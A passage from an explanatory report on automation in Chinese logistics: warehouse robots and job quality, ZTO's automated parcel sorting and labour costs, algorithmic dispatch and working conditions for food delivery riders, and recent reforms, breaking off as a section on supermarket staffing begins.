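| Variety and learning | −5.9 | (−8.4) |
| Support from coworkers | −4.8 | −6.8 |
| Job security | −6.9 | −8.0 |
| Job satisfaction | −6.2 | (−9.7) |
| Intention to look for another job | +8.0 | (+6.5) |
| Alienation | +6.0 | +5.3 |
| Physical demands | (+3.1) | +7.8 |

Robots did the hauling, but workers at robot sites did not report lighter physical demands. They still had to lift each item off a shelf. The robots determined the route and largely set the pace, and workers had to stay at their posts, which left less chance to talk to colleagues. The job also took less skill. An employee who wrote training materials said a picker could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, compared with several weeks for the older methods.

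Workers at robot sites felt less secure, even though managers said they had laid nobody off after adopting robots and personnel records supported this. Neither productivity standards nor actual productivity differed significantly between the technologies, so tougher targets cannot easily explain the lower scores. Conveyor sites scored about as badly as robot sites, so the problem is not unique to robots.

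These differences are moderate, and some depend on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, average job satisfaction was slightly higher at robot sites (6.94 out of 10) than at cart sites (6.84). After accounting for the timing of the survey and a separate workplace programme at some sites, satisfaction was lower at robot sites, by 4.1 on the table's scale. Adjusting for differences between the workers and their jobs widens that gap to 6.2. The gap in decision-making depends less on the adjustments, since it also appears in the raw averages (3.26 out of 5 at robot sites against 3.47 at cart sites). The retailer did not assign robots to warehouses at random. Kowalski found little sign that it had chosen sites where jobs were already worse, but describes the results as correlational.

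### Why the findings can differ

Bai and colleagues asked workers in the Chinese picking trial whether the process for assigning lists was fair, while Kowalski asked workers in the American survey about satisfaction, autonomy and support. A picker can consider the process fair and still find the job dull and lonely.

The changes were also very different. In Alibaba's picking trial, a machine instead of a person gave pickers their lists, and they still walked the same aisles. The main change for them was having one less reason to suspect favouritism. At the American retailer, robots removed much of the walking, the need to know where things were, and the chance to chat on the way, so workers lost parts of the job that some of them valued.

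How long workers had used the technology may also matter. Alibaba's pickers gave their ratings within 15 days, while many of the Americans had worked with their warehouse's technology for much longer. National attitudes are a less convincing explanation for the fairness result, because Americans in the online experiments also preferred assignment by machine.

The packing trial suggests that the systems also differ in whether workers can overrule them. Packers could take a different box from the one recommended. People at the American robot stations could start and stop the machine, but they could not choose its route and had to wait for it before starting the next task. The goods-to-person stations that JD Logistics is installing resemble the American robots more than anything in Alibaba's trials, so the American survey is the closer comparison for the quality of those jobs, although it comes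 from another country and cannot establish cause as firmly as a randomised trial.

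## Automated parcel sorting at the express companies

Once warehouse workers have packed an order, an express company usually takes it to a sorting hub. ZTO Express, the largest of these companies by volume, had eight automated sorting lines in 2016 and 781 at the end of 2025. In 2025 it carried about 13 times as many parcels as in 2015 with slightly fewer employees. Most of the people who sort ZTO's parcels probably never appeared in its headcount, so these figures are not good evidence that automation displaced workers on a huge scale.

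### A parcel's route through a hub

ZTO runs most of its hubs and the trucks between them, while over 6,000 franchisees handle collection and delivery. A parcel normally passes through two hubs, one near the sender and one near the recipient, and each does much the same work:

1. **Unloading.** A telescopic conveyor reaches into the truck, so workers no longer carry parcels across the floor. ZTO adopted these belts in 2015. Someone still has to lift each parcel onto the belt.
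2. **Scanning.** Machines read the barcode and measure the parcel's weight and size while it keeps moving. Image-recognition software checks for prohibited goods.
3. **Sorting.** Software looks up the destination, and the line diverts the parcel to the right exit. In a manual hub, workers read the label and move the parcel themselves.
4. **Loading.** Workers bag the small parcels and stack the load in the next truck, again with the help of a telescopic belt.

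Sorting changed the most. In 2016 ZTO had eight automated sorting lines, all for small parcels. By the end of 2024 it had 596, of which 259 handled large parcels. The machines have mostly taken over scanning, weighing and directing parcels, but people still do much of the lifting.

Franchisees with enough volume can send some parcels straight to the destination hub, skipping the first hub, which reduces ZTO's labour per parcel without any new machines. The franchisees' own workers presumably do part of the sorting instead.

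### ZTO's parcels and workers

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, billion | 2.95 | 17.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Employees at year end | 26,119 | 22,536 | 24,477 | 23,399 |
| Parcels per employee | 113,000 | 754,000 | 1,389,000 | 1,646,000 |

Parcels per worker, in the last row, rise almost fifteenfold, but the row doesn't measure productivity because it leaves out outsourced workers. ZTO used over 57,000 of them at the end of 2020, according to its *2020 Annual Report*. Counting them lowers the 2020 figure from 754,000 parcels per worker to about 214,000.

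If ZTO had no outsourced workers in 2015, its workforce tripled by 2020 and parcels per worker rose to 1.9 times the 2015 level. If it did have some, productivity rose more and the workforce grew less. Either way, the 14% fall in ZTO's own employees over the period is a poor measure of how its total workforce changed.

ZTO Express did not give a number of outsourced workers alongside its headcounts for 2024 and 2025, so the ratio that includes them ends in 2020. Its labour costs can be used instead. The 6.3 billion yuan it paid in labour-related costs in 2020 probably covers both employees and outsourced workers, because it comes to about 79,000 yuan per person across both groups but an implausibly high 280,000 yuan across employees alone.

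Between 2020 and 2023, ZTO's labour spending rose 40%, to 8.8 billion yuan, while its parcel volume grew about 78%. Labour spending per parcel therefore fell by about a fifth, from 0.37 to 0.29 yuan. Pay per worker probably rose, so labour time per parcel probably fell by more than a fifth. For the workforce to stay the same size, pay would have had to rise about 12% a year. If pay rose 5% a year, the workforce would have grown by about a fifth. These figures suggest that the scale effect was probably larger than displacement at ZTO over this period, though the spending also covers drivers and office staff.

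The more recent figures are harder to interpret:

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sorting lines, end of period | 596 | 781 | 782 |
| Employees in sorting | 7,525 | 7,492 | 8,627 |
| Employees in operation support and customer service | 7,154 | 6,906 | 6,425 |
| Sorting cost per parcel | 0.270 yuan | 0.255 yuan | 4% lower than a year earlier |
| Revenue per parcel | 1.28 yuan | 1.25 yuan | 12% higher than a year earlier |

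ZTO added 185 automated sorting lines in 2025, and its own sorting staff barely changed. In the next six months it added one line, and the sorting staff grew by 15%. ZTO may simply have put agency workers on its own payroll, so the increase doesn't show that it switched from automating to hiring. At the end of 2025 it had 88 hubs of its own, with only about 85 sorting employees per hub. The whole network was handling over 100 million parcels a day, so agency workers must have done much of the sorting.

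Labour-related costs at ZTO Express' hubs rose by 432.5 million yuan in 2025. The company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* attributes the increase to higher wages, partly offset by automation. Parcel volume rose 13.3%, so labour cost per parcel fell if labour made up more than about 35% of hub costs in 2024, which seems likely. Automation had not yet been enough to lower ZTO's total spending on hub labour.

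ZTO Express reports that its total sorting cost per parcel fell 3.7%, a figure apparently calculated from costs rounded to whole cents. The fall is about 5% when calculated from the unrounded totals. Part of this saving may come from standard procedures and performance reviews, which the company credits along with the machines.

### A study of 49 listed companies

*Research on the Impact of Logistics Technology Progress on Employment Structure* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) offers broader evidence than one company's accounts. It uses data on 49 listed Chinese logistics companies from 2008 to 2017 to study whether technology changed employment structure, meaning the mix of workers, for example by education or type of job, rather than their total number.

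The researchers measured technical progress with the DEA-Malmquist index. DEA, or data envelopment analysis, compares each company's inputs and outputs with those of the most productive companies in the sample, which form the "frontier". The index then splits a company's change in productivity in two:

productivity change = efficiency change × technical change

Efficiency change measures whether a company moved closer to the frontier, and technical change measures whether the frontier moved. Suppose the best company sorts 100 parcels per hour of labour in one year and 120 in the next, while another goes from 60 to 78. The second company's efficiency rises from 60% to 65% of the best, a factor of 1.083, and the frontier rises by a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the two gives 1.3, the second company's total rise from 60 to 78.

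This method can compare companies with several inputs and outputs without price data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sorting machines. Larger trucks, denser routes, or a boom that fills half-empty hubs can also move the frontier.

Outsourcing is a more serious problem because studies of this kind usually count employees as an input. If a company replaced 200 of its own sorters with agency workers, it would seem to need less labour, and its remaining staff would be more educated on average. The data would appear to show technical progress and a more skilled workforce, although the work itself had not changed. This error would remain unless the researchers also counted payments to the agency as an input.

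The sample used by Lei and colleagues also represents parcel sorting poorly. It ends in 2017, when automated sorting was still new, and ZTO did not list its shares until October 2016. Companies with ten years of listed history are more likely to run ports, shipping or freight businesses. The study is therefore weak evidence about how sorting machines affect the mix of jobs.

### Who received the savings

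In 2020 ZTO reported that productivity per parcel improved by 14.3% for sorting and transport combined. Its price per parcel fell by about 20% that year. Volume grew by about 40%, but gross profit fell by 11.8%, and its share of revenue dropped from 30% to 23%. ZTO thus cut its price per parcel by more than it saved. The lower prices first benefited its franchisees, which pay ZTO a fee for each parcel and were themselves offering lower prices to compete for online merchants.

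ZTO's price per parcel has since become harder to interpret. More of its revenue now comes from "key accounts", large customers who pay ZTO the full delivery fee, and ZTO then pays franchisees from that fee for collection and delivery. This raises revenue per parcel even if prices have not risen. A rough correction is to subtract the increase in what ZTO spends on serving these accounts, which was 5.5 billion yuan in 2025.

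| Change per parcel from a year earlier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and transport cost | −9% | −6% |
| Revenue, after the correction | −13% | −2% |
| Gross profit | −21% | +13% |

ZTO's cost per parcel fell in both 2025 and early 2026. In 2025 all of the savings, and part of ZTO's profit, went to its franchisees and customers. ZTO kept most of the savings in early 2026, most likely because price competition had weakened. In ZTO Express' *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2025 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026), the company's founder, Lai Meisong, credited the government's "anti-involution" policy, a campaign against self-defeating competition, with removing extremely low prices.

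Sorting machines also account for only a minority of the saving. Sorting and transport together cost about 0.06 yuan less per parcel in 2025, and roughly three quarters of that came from transport. ZTO attributes the transport saving to scale, fuller trucks and better route planning. It has also moved to larger trucks, with high-capacity trailers rising from 39% of its fleet in 2016 to 94% in 2024. Fuller and larger trucks also displace labour because they need fewer drivers per parcel, but this effect is separate from the automation of sorting.

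Automation may have caused the higher wages of 2025, in which case hub workers received some of the gain. Competition for workers, which ZTO has described as intense around the big sales events, may equally have caused the increase.

### How price competition reaches couriers

The sender's delivery fee has three parts. The outlet that collects the parcel keeps one, ZTO takes another for sorting and transport, and the third pays the outlet and courier that deliver it. ZTO issues guidelines for this last part, but franchisees set their own prices.

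Suppose a merchant pays 3 yuan per parcel to ship through ZTO and a rival offers 2.70. If ZTO lowers the fee it charges its outlets by 0.06 yuan, the amount it saved per parcel in 2025, the outlets still have to make up the other 0.24 yuan to match the rival's price. They can accept less profit or cut the courier's pay per parcel. A courier who delivers 250 parcels a day at 1 yuan each earns 250 yuan. At 0.90 yuan each, the courier has to deliver 278 parcels to earn the same amount.

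Price competition would put pressure on piece rates even in a network that still sorted by hand, and without savings at the hubs the outlets would have to cover the full 0.30 yuan. In that sense automation can protect couriers' pay. It may also make price wars more likely, because a sorting line costs almost as much half empty as full, which gives the company a reason to fill it with cheap parcels. The accounts cannot show which effect is larger.

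Franchisees can't cut piece rates without limit. ZTO Express warned investors that companies offering fast delivery within cities were competing for the same couriers, and that outlets might have to raise pay. Outlets that could not pay in full or on time would lose staff. ZTO also disclosed that a strike at one franchisee had caused a prolonged suspension of service in a southern city.

Since the third quarter of 2020, ZTO has paid part of the delivery fee directly into couriers' electronic accounts. The franchisee decides the proportion, subject to an amount per delivery that ZTO sets. This protects some of the courier's money if the outlet is short of cash, but it does not guarantee a particular income.

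Couriers can also raise their daily count by leaving parcels at a collection point instead of delivering to each door. ZTO's network had about 100,000 of these "last-mile posts" at the end of 2025. The posts can charge couriers a fee for each parcel, so a courier may deliver more parcels but keep less for each. Anyone comparing piece rates over time would need to subtract that fee.

ZTO's headcount excludes these couriers. ZTO Express' *2024 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* refers to "500,000 partners across the network", a group that seems to include couriers and outlet staff. ZTO's own employees would be about 5% of that number. ZTO's 34 billion parcels in 2024 work out to about 186 per partner per day, assuming no days off.

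### Robots in sorting halls and AI customer service

Robotic arms and humanoid robots are meant to do the lifting that sorting lines leave to people. Some arms are already in regular use, such as those at JD Logistics' parks. A successful demonstration of a humanoid robot does not prove that a hub needs fewer workers, so these robots are better treated as trials until an express company publishes how many parcels they sort over full shifts and how many people have to correct their mistakes.

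ZTO's results show no sign of such a change so far. The company credits automated lines for its lower sorting costs in 2025 and early 2026, and its own sorting staff grew in the first half of 2026. A few hubs may use robots, but they have not visibly reduced ZTO's need for sorters.

Cost is one obstacle to replacing workers with robots. ZTO spent about 79,000 yuan per worker on labour in 2020, which is roughly the most it would have paid each year, including maintenance, for a robot that replaced one person on one shift. A robot that matched a person's speed on three shifts could justify three times that cost, but hubs are busiest when the trucks arrive, so it would probably stand idle for part of the day.

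AI customer service is easier to introduce than automated sorting because it needs no new equipment in the hub. J&T, a rival of ZTO, has reported that AI cut manual workload by about half. That figure does not measure job losses, since staff may have moved to harder complaints or the company may have handled more enquiries with the same team.

ZTO had just over 500 call-centre representatives at the end of 2024. Its automated system answered enquiries outside business hours and passed the complicated ones to a person. Halving the call-centre staff would remove about 250 jobs in a network of some 500,000 people. The effect could be larger at the outlets, which employ their own staff to deal with customers directly.

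ZTO's support and customer service staff fell by 729, or 10%, between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Chatbots may explain some of the decline, but they can't explain all of it, because it was larger than the entire call-centre team. The category also includes people who support the hubs and franchisees.

Automation is also spreading from the hubs to the outlets. J&T Express, which carried 22.07 billion parcels in China in 2025, reported that its outlets there had 26% more automated equipment at the end of the year than in June. Outlets sort parcels again before couriers take them out, so machines could shorten that work and let couriers start their rounds earlier. If the machines also displace sorters, the jobs lost will be at the franchisees that run the outlets rather than at the express company itself.

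## Algorithmic dispatch in food delivery

Food delivery platforms automated the job of the dispatcher, who decides which rider takes which order, and much of the supervisor's job. The industry has no sorting hubs to automate, and people still carry nearly every meal to the customer. Local contractors used to handle both dispatch and supervision. Tu (2025), in *Fissured Workplace in the Digital Age*, reports that contractors often failed to pay wages and that personal ties between managers and riders made dispatch chaotic. The platforms responded by taking over more of the dispatching, pay and discipline.

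Meanwhile, the number of people who earned money delivering for Meituan rose from about 2.7 million in 2018 to 7.45 million in 2023. Tu doesn't say how many dispatchers lost their work. The number was probably small by comparison, since one person could dispatch for a whole station of riders.

Better dispatch also reduced the number of riders needed for a given number of meals. In 2017 Meituan's engineers wrote that improved software let four riders deliver as many orders as five had before. The Chinese magazine Renwu cited them in "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", a 2020 investigation that the left-wing collective Chuang (2020) translated into English. If labour per order fell by a fifth, orders had to grow 25% to keep the same number of riders busy.

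Orders grew much faster than that. Meituan handled 2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2019, an annual rate of about 10 billion. In 2023 it handled 21.9 billion, including goods other than meals, according to TechNode's *Meituan paid $11.3 billion to millions of delivery riders in 2023* (2024). The scale effect was therefore probably larger than displacement, though we can't tell from these totals how many of the extra orders came from cheaper, faster delivery.

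### One order from kitchen to rating

Suppose a customer orders noodles at noon. The software first has to predict how long the delivery will take. *Batching and Matching for Food Delivery in Dynamic Road Networks* (2020) gives a simple formula:

delivery time = max(assignment time + ride to restaurant, cooking time) + ride to customer

The kitchen can cook while the software assigns a rider and the rider travels to the restaurant, so the pickup time depends on whichever takes longer. If the software takes 4 minutes to assign the order, the rider needs 8 to reach the restaurant, the noodles take 15, and the ride to the customer takes 10, the meal arrives after 25 minutes and the rider waits 3 minutes at the restaurant. The 4-minute figure is about the average time before the platform first offered an order to a rider in the Meituan data in *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery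 Pooling* (2025).

One of Meituan's algorithm experts has acknowledged that cooking time is hard to predict. If a restaurant takes 25 minutes to cook noodles and the delivery deadline is 30 minutes, the rider has 5 minutes left for a 10-minute ride. One rider told the magazine Renwu that he had waited 40 minutes for a restaurant to simmer a soup. Restaurants could complain about riders through the app, but riders had no way to rate restaurants.

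The software next looks for a rider who is nearby and heading the right way. Meituan's system usually gave each rider a batch of three to five orders. Five orders mean ten stops, and each pick-up must come before its delivery, so the number of possible sequences for one rider is:

10! / 2⁵ = 113,400

Batching orders saves labour because delivering two meals from the same shopping centre to the same office tower takes little longer than delivering one. But a single delay then affects every later order. One rider carried seven or eight meals into a crowded Beijing hospital at lunchtime, waited for the lift, and delivered the next six late.

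The app also suggests a route. Riders complained that it measured distances in a straight line or gave walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. A rider in Guizhou had a screenshot of a route that ran against the traffic for nearly two kilometres.

Customers can follow the rider on a map and call to hurry him. Some customers saw an earlier arrival time than the rider did. One rider thought he had ten minutes left when the customer complained that he was late.

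After delivery the customer rates the rider, and the platform combines ratings, punctuality and the number of orders into a rank. *Hunger for profit* (Chan, 2021) describes a platform that in 2017 and 2018 paid its top-ranked riders an extra 1.5 yuan per order and riders three ranks lower an extra 0.8 yuan. The bonus reset to zero at the start of each period, so riders had to keep earning it.

Riders faced penalties as well as bonuses. Around 2020, a freelance rider lost half the fee for an order that was even a minute late. A Meituan rider in Hunan said he was docked 0.1 yuan if his on-time rate fell below 98%, and 0.2 yuan if it fell below 97%. If this applied to every order, as he implied, the 31st late delivery in a month of 1,000 orders would raise the total deduction from 100 to 200 yuan.

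Some of the pressure that riders attribute to the algorithm comes from supervisors, who have kept part of their old job. Zhang and Chan describe a half-hour roll call at which a supervisor read out the team's rates of late deliveries and bad reviews. In heavy rain, when the software could not cope, station managers moved orders between riders by hand. The software assigned each rider at most 12 orders, but a manager could assign more, and one put the maximum at 26. An Ele.me supervisor said the aim of stepping in was to make every rider work at the limit.

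### How speeding can shorten everyone's deadline

Software that sets deadlines from past delivery times can tighten them without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose a three-kilometre delivery takes 32 minutes for a rider who obeys the traffic rules and 27 for one who rides against the traffic. (A rider in the Shanghai suburbs estimated that he saved about five minutes per order this way.) Suppose also that the software records the times but not how people rode, and each month sets the new deadline at the average recorded time plus two minutes. The deadline then gets shorter as more riders ride against the traffic.

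| Month | Riders breaking the rules | Average time | Next month's deadline | Spare time for a rider who obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31 min | 33 min | 1 min |
| 2 | 40% | 30 min | 32 min | none |
| 3 | 80% | 28 min | 30 min | 2 min late |
| 4 | 100% | 27 min | 29 min | 3 min late |

After the first month, careful riders have only a minute to spare, so one extra red light makes them late. Some start to break the rules, the average delivery time falls, and the software cuts the deadline again. The deadline settles at 29 minutes because everyone is taking the shortcut, and it will fall further if riders find another. The percentages are invented, but the mechanism requires only software that treats recorded times as feasible and a penalty for being late.

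Chan writes that the platforms' systems shortened delivery times after riders found shortcuts. Chan bases this on fieldwork with riders, not on the code, and a Meituan engineer told Renwu that the details were a trade secret. Deadlines did fall. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

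He also remembered three separate notices from the platform telling stations to speed up, which suggests that the cuts came more from managers' decisions than from software gradually learning. Better routes and denser orders could also have shortened delivery times. The learning loop is plausible, but how much of the reduction it caused is unknown.

Platforms can also design dispatch software for other goals. Weng and Yu (2021), in *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, argue that platforms designed it mainly to please customers or to minimise the number of riders. They propose an algorithm that minimises riders' waiting time while maintaining a set service standard. Their proposal is theoretical, but it shows that short deadlines and long unpaid waits result partly from what a company sets its software to optimise.

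### Accidents and burnout

In her 2019 study of Baidu Deliveries, Ele.me and Meituan, Sun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, found that riders developed their own ways to manage and sometimes subvert the platforms' algorithms. Speeding is one of them. She told Renwu that shrinking deadlines were the main cause of the rise in accidents.

Renwu's reporters spoke to about 30 riders during a half-year investigation. None of the riders' scooters met the national standard, which limits speed to 25 kilometres an hour, and most could reach about 40. One Ele.me rider in Shanghai estimated that he would deliver half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law.

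Police figures in Renwu's report show that the work was dangerous. In Shanghai, a delivery rider was killed or injured about every two days in the first half of 2017. Chengdu's police reported 196 accidents and 155 casualties among riders in 2018. These counts don't account for the number of orders or the distance travelled. The workforce was growing quickly, so accidents would probably have increased even if deadlines had stayed the same.

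The police counts and interviews do not include similar areas where deadlines stayed the same, so they cannot be used to estimate how deadline changes affected injuries. They do clearly show how riders come to choose between running a red light and delivering an order late.

Chan and her team interviewed 32 riders in Beijing in 2017 and 2018, and Chan also rode along on deliveries. All the interviewees were male rural migrants who worked full-time for at least one platform. Several described the same problems as Renwu's riders, including short deadlines and pressure to run red lights. Neither group of riders was a random sample.

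In *Life against algorithmic management*, Dong, Zhang and Wu (2025) surveyed a larger group, 953 riders, about exhaustion, detachment from other people and sense of achievement. The average burnout score was 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. They classed 74% of riders as moderately burnt out and 22% as highly burnt out. But their "moderate" band runs from 2 to 4, half the length of the scale, so it includes almost anyone who gave middling answers. The survey also has no comparison group, such as factory workers.

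Negative customer feedback and slow restaurants had the strongest links with riders' burnout. Monitoring, strict work rules and penalties were also linked to it. The way the software calculates delivery times was linked to burnout when considered alone, but was not significant once the researchers considered all the factors together. Riders may notice a tight deadline mainly when a restaurant is slow or a customer is angry.

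The researchers acknowledge that their survey can't show that any of these things caused burnout. The same riders reported their exhaustion and their working conditions at the same time, and an exhausted rider may judge every rule more harshly. Longer-serving riders were less burnt out, perhaps because they had learned to cope, or because the most exhausted had already quit.

### Who employs the riders

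At first, platforms employed some riders directly, with overtime pay and social insurance, and used contractors to supply many others. In late 2015, Ele.me and Meituan also opened their apps to freelancers, who can work for several platforms at once. From 2017, platforms replaced direct employees with riders supplied by contractors in cities such as Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai.

Tu, drawing on interviews with platform managers, argues that software made this outsourcing practical. Companies normally hesitate to contract out their core business because they fear losing control over quality. But with satellite tracking, customer ratings and algorithmic dispatch, a food platform can direct each delivery even though another firm recruits and trains the rider. Because the two firms divide the employer's role, it is hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

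Some contractors use online services that register their riders as one-person businesses. In disputes from various kinds of platform work that Tu cites, courts recognised an employment relationship in 8.3% of cases involving workers registered this way, compared with 98.6% of cases where a labour agency had supplied the worker. These figures cover only disputes that reached a court, but they show how much the form of the contract can matter when the daily work is much the same.

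Outsourcing was a business decision that the technology made easier but did not require. JD.com, which also delivers meals through an app with deadlines, hired full-time riders directly when it entered the market in 2025.

### Pay and hours

In 2024 Meituan published a report on riders' earnings, and critics quickly disputed what its averages meant. The table gives the report's monthly figures, as reported in Sixth Tone's *Meituan Report on Delivery Workforce Provokes Pushback* (2024). Full-time riders are those in a scheme that sets monthly quotas for hours and deliveries.

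| Average monthly income, yuan | Largest cities | Smaller cities |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time riders in the quota scheme | 11,014 | 7,197 |
| Part-time riders | 7,354 | 5,556 |

Caixin's *Meituan debunks rumor it employs 80,000 masters of the road* (2024) puts average monthly earnings at 6,803 yuan for delivery workers, compared with 6,043 for blue-collar workers in general. The official average wage in Shanghai was about 12,300 yuan a month, somewhat more than Meituan reported for full-time riders in the largest cities.

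Those monthly averages are useful for regular riders, but they don't describe everyone who delivers for Meituan. The company's 7.45 million riders earned just over 80 billion yuan in 2023, or about 10,700 yuan each for the year. At 6,803 yuan a month, that total would pay only about 980,000 people for a full year, so multiplying the monthly average by 7.45 million would greatly overstate total earnings. Some 48% of riders worked fewer than 30 days, and only 11%, about 820,000 people, worked more than 260.

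Pay per order looks much less generous. TechNode divides the 80 billion yuan by Meituan's 21.9 billion orders and gets 3.65 yuan per delivery, though the true figure is higher if restaurants' own staff delivered some of the orders. Even so, a regular rider has to make many deliveries to reach the monthly averages.

Working hours affect riders' hourly pay more than most of their expenses do. A rider who earns 11,014 yuan a month working 10 hours a day for 26 days makes about 42 yuan an hour. At 12 hours a day for 30 days, that falls to about 31 yuan. Riders told Renwu they paid around 200 yuan a month to rent a scooter and 106 yuan for accident insurance. Together these would take about 4% of full-time riders' average income in smaller cities, before repairs and batteries. The lack of a pension and other social insurance is probably a larger loss, but it does not appear in monthly income.

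Sun's surveys suggest that riders' hours increased. The share of surveyed full-time riders who worked more than 10 hours a day rose from 36.5% in 2018 to 62.6% in 2021, Sixth Tone reports. Sun attributes the change to competition from new riders and to algorithms that forced some riders to work longer for the same income. The two causes are hard to separate, especially because the pandemic brought in many people who had lost other work.

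More recent figures are consistent with wide differences in pay. In Dong and colleagues' survey of riders across China, 91% earned between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan a month, and only 4.4% earned more. Three quarters of them worked full-time. Meituan's average of 11,000 yuan is compatible with these results because it covers only the largest cities, but it is a poor guide to what a typical rider earns.

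None of these figures isolates the effect of dispatch software on pay. The software lets a rider complete more orders per hour, which raises income at a given piece rate. It also makes the job easy for newcomers to learn, and more newcomers push the piece rate down. One rider in Chan's study saw his monthly income fall from nearly 10,000 yuan to about 5,000. He remembered the fee for unclaimed orders rising to 10, 15 and then 20 yuan, but by the time of the interview, someone would take a 5-yuan order within a second.

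### Why people take the job

The platforms' strongest defence is that almost anyone can quickly start earning money. A freelancer needs a phone and a vehicle but no qualifications. Meituan's research institute reported that 336,000 new riders registered during the pandemic. Former factory workers were the largest group, followed by salespeople. For someone who had just lost a factory job, the alternative was often no income.

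Riders gave other reasons. One man in Chan's study had gone unpaid on construction sites, so he valued being able to withdraw his earnings to his bank account within 48 hours. Others liked that they could take a day off without asking a manager. Low-end restaurants in Beijing paid their delivery staff 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month. A former KFC rider told Renwu that he had earned at most 5,000 there and about 10,000 on Meituan before 2017.

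That flexibility is most useful to people who don't rely on the income. A student who delivers for three weeks can turn down a bad order, but a migrant who supports a family usually can't, and freelancers who refuse too often are offered fewer orders. The 48% who worked fewer than 30 days in 2023 may include both people who wanted a little extra income and people who tried the job and quit, but Meituan's figures do not separate them.

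### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The platforms had softened their rules before. The day after Renwu's article appeared in 2020, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway, and Ele.me let customers give riders an extra five or ten minutes. In 2021 the government told platforms to guarantee all riders, even those without a formal employment relationship, a minimum wage and rest periods. An injury insurance scheme followed in 2022, and platforms pay into it for each order. By 2024 it covered 4.5 million of Meituan's riders.

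JD.com announced its entry into food delivery on 11 February 2025. Eight days later, Meituan said it would provide social insurance for full-time and stable part-time riders from the second quarter, according to Caixin's *Meituan to Provide Social Security Benefits for Delivery Riders* (2025). Competition for riders may well have influenced the timing, although the government had been pressing platforms for years. The plan left out the occasional riders who make up most of the workforce, and the announcement does not show how many people actually received cover.

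Meituan also phased out fines for lateness. It tested the change on dedicated riders in 2022 and on freelancers in the city of Quanzhou in December 2024, then extended it nationwide, according to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026). Riders now lose points instead of money for late deliveries. Those who lose too many have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time, so repeated lateness can still cost them several days' income.

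Deadlines have also become more flexible. In late July 2026, parts of Suzhou introduced a system that extends riders' deadlines by the time they spend waiting at red lights, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). One Suzhou rider said, "There is no need to run red lights anymore." Meituan, Taobao Flash Shopping and JD.com promised the same for Beijing in August. A JD.com rider in Tianjin reported getting about 50 minutes in heavy rain for orders that normally allowed 30, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026).

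Adding back the waiting time weakens the loop in the worked example, because running a light no longer helps a rider meet the deadline. Riders still have a reason to hurry, though, because they are paid per order and can use the time they save at a junction for another delivery. Meituan has added a reward for stopping at lights. It spent 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million of these rewards in 2025, according to 云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*. That is about 55 yuan per reward.

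Meituan now reminds riders to rest after 8 hours and logs them off after 12. The 12-hour limit counts only time when a rider has an active order, so a rider who spends three hours waiting between orders could be out for 15 hours before being logged off, and could then switch to a competitor's app.

Other protections depend on the platform and the type of rider. JD.com pays some riders a summer allowance of 300 yuan a month, while a Meituan rider in Nanchang told Xinhua he received none. Meituan's 2026 winter programme offers heated jackets and medical cover, and is meant to reach more than a million riders in 186 cities, according to People's Daily Online's *Delivery firm to better protect riders in winter across 186 cities* (2026).

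The government has made the algorithms a subject of collective negotiation. In March 2026 the national trade union federation, the labour ministry and two business associations issued guidelines on how platforms should negotiate their rules with workers. 赵 reports that by 10 November, 18 large platforms in food delivery, parcels, ride-hailing and freight had signed agreements covering over 25 million workers. The agreements require platforms to disclose more about how they assign and price orders, and to give people a larger role in handling appeals.

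How much will change in practice is uncertain. The economist Pan Helin, who advises the industry ministry, told Zhao that platforms had not fully carried out some earlier reforms and that supervision had been inadequate. The union federation plans a second round of negotiations in individual cities and says it will monitor compliance. It also wants to extend the agreements to the platforms' partner companies, which include the contractors that employ many of the full-time food delivery riders.

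Some promised changes are still at the trial stage. In June 2026 Meituan said it was exploring ways to recognise difficult deliveries automatically and give riders more time and extra pay for them, according to 每日经济新闻's *美团：将持续优化计价、时长预估、路径规范等算法* (2026). These changes would address two of the riders' oldest complaints, but only if the software can detect obstacles such as a crowded hospital lift.

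So far, the evidence that conditions have improved comes mainly from Meituan and from riders interviewed by state media. In one trial, Meituan gave restaurants devices for managing food preparation and changed its dispatch rules. It reports that waiting time per order at those restaurants fell 18% from a year earlier. That would benefit riders, who aren't paid for waiting. But 云飞 gives no figure for similar restaurants outside the trial, where waiting may also have fallen.

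The reforms reached some places before others, which could provide better evidence. Quanzhou's freelancers stopped paying fines before those in most other cities, and parts of Suzhou had the red-light system before Beijing did. Researchers could compare accidents, hours and earnings in these places with those in similar places that changed later. They would need the platforms' delivery records, including those of riders who quit, and accident data from the police or insurers.

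## Shops, online sales and unmanned stores

Riders also deliver groceries, many of them from supermarkets that have been losing sales and cutting staff. Sun Art, which runs the RT-Mart hypermarkets, has kept nearly all its stores since 2024 but employs fewer store staff. Its competitor Yonghui has closed more than half its stores. Falling sales and competition explain the job losses at both companies better than automation does, although automated checkouts can also reduce the number of cashiers a store needs.

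### Sun Art: the same stores with fewer staff

Sun Art's profit fell in 2015, as online shopping was growing fast. It was the first fall since the company's 2011 stock market listing, and its chairman said pressure from e-commerce would persist, according to Inside Retail Asia. The company still opened 38 stores that year, for a total of 409. It now has about 500, but its revenue has fallen from 91.9 billion yuan in 2014, according to Sun Art Retail's *Financial Results Announcement For The Year Ended 31 December 2014*, to 63.4 billion in the year to March 2026. Sales per store have roughly halved, even before adjusting for inflation.

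The table uses Sun Art Retail's *Annual Report 2024/2025* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The March 2024 store count is calculated from later openings and closures.

| Year to March | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
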